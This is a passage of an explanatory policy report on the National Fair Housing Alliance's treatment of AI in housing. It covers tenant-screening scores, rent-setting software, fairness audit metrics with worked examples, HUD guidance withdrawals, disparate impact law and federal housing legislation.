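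The landlords chose to use SafeRent and required a minimum score, but SafeRent decided what went into the score. A landlord who sees only a number can't tell that the formula left out a voucher. It would make sense to hold the company responsible for the formula and the landlord responsible for how they used it. HUD took much the same position in its 2024 guidance on tenant screening, which TechEquity summarizes as making both responsible, but courts don't have to follow HUD's guidance.

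NFHA's 2025 AI chapter doesn't mention the SafeRent case. It would have supported the chapter's argument better than the survey did, because it involved a particular product, named applicants and a specific way the score could have disadvantaged one group.

### Rent-setting software

The 2025 chapter also covers software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, a leading supplier, under antitrust law, alleging that the company pooled private data from competing landlords and so helped them coordinate prices. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current nonpublic data to recommend rents and would accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

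Higher rents harm tenants but aren't in themselves discrimination. If software raised every rent in a city by 5 percent, tenants of all races would pay more. The increase might hurt Black and Latino renters more than White renters. NFHA's 2024 edition reports that 57 percent of Black renters and 54 percent of Latino renters spent over 30 percent of their income on housing in 2022, compared with about 45 percent of White renters. A fair housing claim would still need evidence about the pricing itself, for example that the software set higher rents for similar apartments in Black neighborhoods. NFHA cites no such evidence, and the RealPage suit was not about race.

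### AI agents, home surveillance and data centers

NFHA's evidence is thinnest on the other three technologies. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could discriminate in lending or marketing by discouraging some customers or offering them worse terms. NFHA says companies are adopting agents faster, but the source it cites is a study of state legislation. NFHA gives no example of an agent that treated a protected group worse.

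NFHA's lab has done more useful work on lending than the chapter suggests. The lab's research page describes a 2024 study with FairPlay AI of "distribution matching", a technique for making a model's results more similar across groups. In preliminary results, the technique reduced disparities for groups such as Black and Hispanic borrowers by up to 13 percent in underwriting and up to 20 percent in pricing, with no loss of accuracy. A lender would find it hard to defend a model against a disparate impact claim if a fairer one predicted defaults just as well. According to the study, its data were limited.

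NFHA names two surveillance products, Nest home cameras and Flock license plate cameras, and warns about heavier monitoring of "economically vulnerable neighborhoods". A landlord could discriminate by installing cameras only where most tenants are Black, or by using footage to enforce lease rules against some families and not others, but the chapter describes no such case. Monitoring poor neighborhoods more closely would not be enough for a claim under the Fair Housing Act, because income is not a protected characteristic.

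Data centers are the topic least related to algorithmic bias, because any discrimination would come from where officials allow them to be built. NFHA argues that data centers can strain local infrastructure, change land values and push people out. Its sources document the industry's growth but do not show how data centers affect any protected group.

Akinwumi's post gives a more specific example from Memphis. Speakers at the conference alleged that a data center had run dozens of gas turbines without the required air quality reviews, and that emergency visits for children's breathing problems had risen in a historic Black neighborhood. If these allegations are true, this is a serious environmental harm. Whether it is also housing discrimination would depend on how officials chose the site and whether they treated other neighborhoods differently.

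### The count of state AI bills

NFHA ends the 2025 chapter by saying that state legislatures had introduced over 80 AI bills as of early 2025, "with ten specifically addressing housing-related uses of AI", up from two in 2023. The footnote cites a news story about inflation. The correct source is in the previous footnote, attached to the claim about AI agents, so the footnotes seem to be off by one.

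That source is Knox (2025), in *Landscape of AI Legislation*, a study from a joint project of NFHA and the University of Michigan. It shows that NFHA combined figures from two different years:

| Year | AI bills introduced | Bills on AI and housing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 135 | 2 |
| 2024 | 480 | 10 |
| 2025, first quarter | Over 80 | 3 |

The ten housing bills were therefore about 2 percent of the 480 introduced in 2024, not an eighth of the 80 introduced in early 2025. When Knox wrote, two of the ten had failed and eight were pending. Eight of the ten concerned rent-setting software. Only two, both in New York, proposed rules for landlords' use of automated tools in housing decisions, the subject closest to discrimination. The bills are evidence that legislators were worried about rents, but they don't show much interest in algorithmic bias.

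### The 2026 chapter

The 2026 chapter is titled "AI & Fair Housing 2025: The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation". The contents page of NFHA's 2026 edition lists six topics: federal housing agencies' use of AI, adoption by real estate professionals, property insurance, infrastructure, incidents and policy. The headings don't include NFHA's findings, but they do show a change of emphasis, from what a technology might do to which institutions are using it. The section on federal agencies is the longest, at about two pages.

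Other sources support the "adoption" half of the title. According to an August 2026 report in RISMedia, a real estate news outlet, Akinwumi told a Realtors' webinar that 42 percent of Realtors used AI weekly and 69 percent monthly. Like the Realtor.com survey, these figures measure use, not discrimination. The "AI Incidents" section could be the most valuable addition if it documents actual cases, because the 2025 chapter has few.

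The "deregulation" half is accurate for federal civil rights rules. HUD has proposed rescinding its disparate impact rule (Rusovski, 2026, *Managing New Fair Housing Risks Of AI Leasing Agents*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has narrowed disparate impact in its fair lending rule, and NFHA is suing over the change. NFHA's lab used four language models to classify the public comments on each proposal. It found that most substantive comments on HUD's proposal opposed it, and it found significant opposition to the bureau's. People who comment on a rule are not a representative sample of the public, though the lab titled its report on the lending rule "The People of America Said No".

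Outside civil rights law, AI policy is more mixed. NCSHA's *Washington Report* (2026), a newsletter from the association of state housing finance agencies, describes a White House effort to limit states' power to regulate AI. It also reports that in March 2026 Freddie Mac, the government-controlled mortgage company, began requiring the mortgage companies it works with to document how they use AI and show that they have procedures for managing the risks.

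## What have the reports asked lawmakers to do about technology?

NFHA's requests have become much more demanding since 2019, when it mainly wanted the technology and housing industries to train people and improve their data. By 2025 it wanted Congress to require fairness audits and HUD to make companies disclose how their models work. It also wanted applicants who are rejected to have a right to human review. Federal civil rights agencies have mostly moved in the opposite direction. NFHA's clearest success in Congress has been on home appraisals.

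### The requests from 2019 to 2026

| Edition | Main technology requests | Addressed to | New since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fair housing training, testing of models, better data, industry standards, a more diverse workforce; stronger federal powers over algorithms | Mostly industry, also Congress | – |
| 2024 | "Comprehensive responsible AI legislation" | Congress | One broad law in place of a list for industry |
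| 2025 | Mandatory audits, disclosure to HUD, explanations, human review, data rights, reviews of data centers | Congress, HUD and the administration | Specific duties for companies and rights for applicants |

In its 2019 report, NFHA asked Congress to give federal agencies enough authority to rein in automated decisions, and to fund education and enforcement. These requests are in a passage on disparate impact, because HUD had just proposed new defenses against disparate impact claims, including some for companies that use algorithms. The report also has a separate list of seven recommendations for industry, most of them too general for anyone to check whether a company had followed them. One is to "update regulatory guidance", which only regulators can do.

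In the 2024 edition, NFHA asked for a new law in one paragraph of a recommendation otherwise about housing costs. It wrote that civil rights laws already apply to automated systems but that "gaps in protections exist". It didn't name the gaps or say what the new law should contain, though a footnote refers readers to Senate testimony by its president, Lisa Rice. NFHA also asked for more money for state and local agencies, partly so they could keep up with technology.

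Two of the five recommendations in the 2025 edition are about AI, as is one of the four in the 2026 edition, "Protect Civil Rights in Housing-Related AI and Automated Systems". NFHA had explained its position in more detail that July in a separate statement of principles.

### What the 2025 edition asks for

The fourth recommendation in the 2025 edition describes what AI legislation should cover. Developers would analyze fairness at every stage, from collecting data to deploying the system, and would keep auditing the system afterward. Companies would have to explain automated decisions. Consumers would own their data, and using it would require their meaningful consent. Federal agencies would clarify what compliance requires and train their staff to recognize algorithmic bias.

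The fifth is more specific:

- Congress would require fairness audits of all housing-related AI, including tools for tenant screening, pricing, appraisal and marketing.
- HUD would run an oversight program in which companies disclose their models' features, input data and performance, and consumers can appeal to a human.
- Data centers would need an equity and environmental justice assessment before approval.
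- A national framework would give tenants and applicants the right to know when a company uses AI, to get a clear explanation and to seek human review.

NFHA says the framework should follow "emerging state laws" but doesn't name any. The data center proposal would be difficult for Congress to carry out directly because local governments make most zoning decisions in the United States, but Congress could attach conditions to federal money or permits.

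The right to own data would also be hard to apply to tenant screening. Applicants with bad records would have the most reason to withhold them, so landlords would probably treat a missing record as a warning. Eviction filings are usually public court records, so it isn't clear what owning them would mean.

### A rejected applicant under these rules

Suppose a renter named Carla applies for an apartment. Six years ago a landlord filed an eviction case against her, but a judge dismissed it. She has a housing voucher that would pay most of the rent. A screening company gives her a score of 560, below the landlord's minimum of 600, and she gets a rejection by email.

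Federal credit reporting law already requires the landlord to tell Carla which company supplied the report, and it lets her dispute mistakes in it. But the eviction filing did happen, so there may be no mistake to correct. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights says challenging a screening result is difficult, "when it is even possible".

NFHA's 2025 proposals would change the process at four points:

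1. Before Carla applies, an auditor tests the screening product for unjustified differences between groups. The company also tells HUD what goes into the score, so HUD can see that the formula counts dismissed cases and ignores vouchers.
2. When she applies, the landlord tells her that software will score her.
3. After the rejection, she gets a reason she can use, such as "an eviction filing lowered your score".
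4. She appeals, and a person looks at the dismissal and the voucher before making a final decision.

Carla could win her appeal and still lose the apartment. NFHA doesn't say whether the landlord or the screening company would hear the appeal, how long it could take, or whether the landlord would have to hold the apartment in the meantime. If the review took two weeks, the landlord could rent to someone else after three days.

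The National Apartment Association, a landlord group, has asked HUD to drop its requirement for individualized assessments and shorten the time applicants get to dispute inaccurate information, according to its *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*. It also wants landlords to be free to set clear rules about which criminal convictions count. Fixed rules are faster, and they leave less room for a manager to make exceptions only for applicants he likes. But a fixed rule that contains a mistake, like the one in Carla's case, repeats it every time. One way to meet both concerns would be to keep human review and audit the reviewers' decisions along with the scores.

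### What would a fairness audit measure?

The 2025 recommendations don't specify which measure auditors should use or how large a gap is too large. These choices could determine whether a product passes an audit.

The simplest audit compares approval rates. Imagine that 100 people from each of two groups apply for similar apartments, and that we somehow know who would pay the rent reliably:

| | Group A | Group B |
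|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would pay reliably | 70 | 50 |
| Approved | 60 | 45 |
| Reliable payers approved | 56 of 70 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

Group B's approval rate is 45 percent, three quarters of Group A's 60 percent. US employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb that treats a ratio under four fifths as a warning sign, and the software fails by that standard. But an auditor who looked only at reliable payers would pass it, because it approved 80 percent of them in both groups.

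Now suppose the company stops counting dismissed eviction cases. Approvals rise to 61 in Group A and 52 in Group B, and about the same share of approved tenants pay reliably. The ratio is now 85 percent, so the software passes the first test. But if all the extra approvals went to reliable payers, the software would approve 57 of the 70 reliable payers in Group A (81 percent) and 47 of the 50 in Group B (94 percent). The second test, which showed no gap before, would now show one in Group B's favor.

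Neither test is simply the right one. Comparing approval rates is easy and shows who is getting housing, but it ignores real differences in ability to pay, including those that past discrimination helped cause. Comparing reliable payers accounts for those differences, but it depends on how rejected applicants would have paid, which the auditor has to guess.

A third approach fits disparate impact law better. The auditor looks for a change that would narrow the gap and still meet the landlord's business need, as ignoring dismissed cases did here. The auditor doesn't have to choose one correct ratio, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy a company should give up for a fairer result. NFHA's lab has reported some reductions in lending disparities without reducing accuracy. It doesn't assume this is always possible. NFHA's *Blog & Resources* page lists a paper on finding less discriminatory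 algorithms whose title refers to "fairness-accuracy trade-offs".

An audit also needs a large enough sample. If a landlord approves 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from another, the ratio is the same 75 percent, but a gap that small could easily arise by chance. Most landlords have too few applicants for a useful audit, so the screening companies would have to pool results from many landlords. Differences in the landlords' minimum scores complicate pooling, because the same scoring system can produce a small gap at a minimum of 600 and a large one at 650.

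Approval rates also can't be used to audit most of the other tools on NFHA's list. An auditor could instead compare an appraisal model's estimates with sale prices in different neighborhoods, or check who was shown an ad. A law that required "fairness audits" without defining them would let each company choose a test it expected to pass.

### Cost, trade secrets and data on race

In its *AI Policy Principles*, NFHA (2026) asks for independent safety audits of all AI models before release, "not only frontier models" (the most advanced ones). It also wants small businesses to be able to compete without "insurmountable barriers to entry". These principles conflict, because a startup would find it harder to afford audits than a national screening company would. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by matching the audit to the risk, though NFHA doesn't propose this. A product that scores a million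 renters would get a full audit, and a small landlord's spreadsheet would get a lighter check.

Companies can also object that disclosing a model's features would help competitors copy it and applicants game it. The 2025 edition doesn't say whether the disclosures to HUD would be public, but they wouldn't have to be, since an auditor or regulator could examine a model under a duty of confidentiality. NFHA now asks for "clear access rights" to internal information, including audits and compliance reviews, in a passage about government agencies, individuals and private groups that enforce the law. Access for private groups is harder to justify, because NFHA and its members sometimes sue the companies whose files they would read.

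The third problem is that an auditor can't compare racial groups without knowing or estimating applicants' race. Mortgage lenders collect this information under federal law, but landlords generally don't, and many applicants would be uneasy if they started. NFHA's principles also call for limits on collecting and using personal data. Auditors can estimate race from names and addresses, with some error, or send invented applications that differ only in a protected characteristic. NFHA's lab did something similar when it tested chatbots for steering. With invented applications, auditors don't have to collect sensitive data, but they can miss bias that comes from real credit and court records.

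### HUD's 2024 guidance and its partial withdrawal

HUD had already done some of what NFHA wanted. In May 2024, HUD (2024) released two guidance documents on how the Fair Housing Act applies to AI, one on tenant screening and one on targeted housing ads. The tenant-screening guidance is for both landlords and screening companies. In it, HUD accepts that landlords have a legitimate interest in choosing tenants who will pay, and recommends ways to screen them without discriminating. The National Consumer Law Center called the guidance "strong and comprehensive" in *New Guidance Suggests Remedies for Tenant Screening Practices*.

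HUD withdrew the advertising guidance effective September 17, 2025, about two months before NFHA published its request for a new HUD oversight program. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists it among eight withdrawn documents. Renee Williams reports in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (2026) that a second notice in July 2026 listed 13 more, including advice on criminal records and on proving appraisal discrimination.

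The 2024 tenant-screening guidance isn't on either list, but it could still be withdrawn, because HUD is still reviewing its guidance and has withdrawn related advice on criminal records. Discriminatory ads are still illegal even though HUD withdrew the advertising document, and HUD says in the same notice that it will continue to enforce the text of the Act.

The disclosure program NFHA proposed is very unlikely under the current administration, because HUD says it will issue guidance only when the guidance is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. Requiring companies to report their models' features and performance would add to those burdens.

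### The federal retreat from disparate impact

If HUD removes its disparate impact rule, as it has proposed, people could still sue because the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But courts would have to work out the details without the rule, and victims could expect less help from HUD.

The notice withdrawing the guidance states the department's general view that equal treatment guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equality of outcome". Disparate impact doesn't require equal outcomes, since a company can justify a policy that produces unequal ones. But a company afraid of lawsuits might still adjust its decisions until the groups' approval rates matched, and the Supreme Court warned in 2015 against applying the doctrine in a way that led to quotas. An audit law with a fixed approval ratio would increase that risk more than a law that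 called on companies to look for fairer alternatives.

NFHA argues in the 2025 edition that the disparate impact doctrine makes landlords and lenders use "the fairest policy available" and protects people of all backgrounds. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Impact Fund also filed comments against HUD's proposal, as Rusovski reports. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), an industry group, opposed it too. NAR (2026) argued that disparate impact is settled law and that HUD should keep using it to protect property rights, particularly against discriminatory local government policies. Support for the doctrine therefore extends beyond civil rights groups, although NAR's opposition to the proposal isn't an endorsement of NFHA's plans for AI.

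The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's narrower rule on credit may matter more for lending models. It applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that law allows disparate impact claims, so borrowers have weaker legal grounds for such claims than renters do, although mortgage borrowers can still use the Fair Housing Act. NFHA's *Blog & Resources* page lists an amended complaint, dated August 11, 2026, in its suit against the bureau.

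Other departments are making similar changes. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact standard in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). But fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing and lending, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. For a renter like Carla, the chance of government help with an algorithmic bias claim may increasingly depend on where she lives.

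### The ROAD to Housing Act

Congress has been more receptive on appraisals. By July 2026 it had passed the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a broad housing law (Tyler Williams, 2026, *Voters in all parties support federal housing help beyond the ROAD*). Section 704 of the law is the Appraisal Modernization Act, which NFHA had endorsed in its 2025 report.

As NFHA described it at the time, the bill would have required lenders to standardize how borrowers request a "reconsideration of value", an appeal against an appraisal that seems wrong. The bill also called for a study of whether a public appraisal database was feasible. Such a database could help researchers look for patterns that a single homeowner can't see. If it included estimates from automated valuation models, researchers could look for patterns in those too.

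The appeal is similar to the human review NFHA wants for tenants, but it applies to a home's value rather than a screening score. It also goes against recent HUD policy, since HUD rescinded its standards for handling these appeals on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration in March 2025. NFHA has since written to agency heads about carrying out the new law, and the 2026 edition includes a recommendation on doing so.

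### NFHA's position in 2026

NFHA's *AI Policy Principles*, dated July 13, 2026, go further than the 2025 recommendations. The auditors would be independent third parties, and regulators could review systems before release. Consumers could refuse AI processing without losing service, paying more or getting a worse result, and companies would have to offer them a human alternative. Carla could therefore ask for a human decision at the start instead of appealing after a rejection.

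The principles are also clearer about who is responsible. In 2025 NFHA wrote that "lenders and housing providers" must ensure compliance, but did not mention the companies that build the tools. It now wants developers, vendors, companies that use the tools and individual users to be liable according to their roles, and it wants records kept of how each system was trained and monitored. This addresses the question that divided the courts in the CoreLogic and SafeRent cases, though lawmakers would still have to define each role.

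NFHA now asks for community-led decisions about data center sites and for local benefits to be negotiated before construction starts. It also asks policymakers to encourage benchmarks designed for housing and lending. These would be a first step toward a fairness metric, which NFHA still doesn't propose.

In September 2026, NFHA also helped lead 27 organizations in asking the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to ban "surveillance pricing". Companies that use this practice decide what to charge people based on what they know about them. Smith (2026), in *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition*, describes the request as a response to the commission's proposed policy on personalized pricing. A ban would be simpler to enforce than an audit requirement because nobody would have to decide how large a gap between groups was acceptable. But it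 would also prohibit personalized discounts that help poorer customers, unless the commission exempted them.
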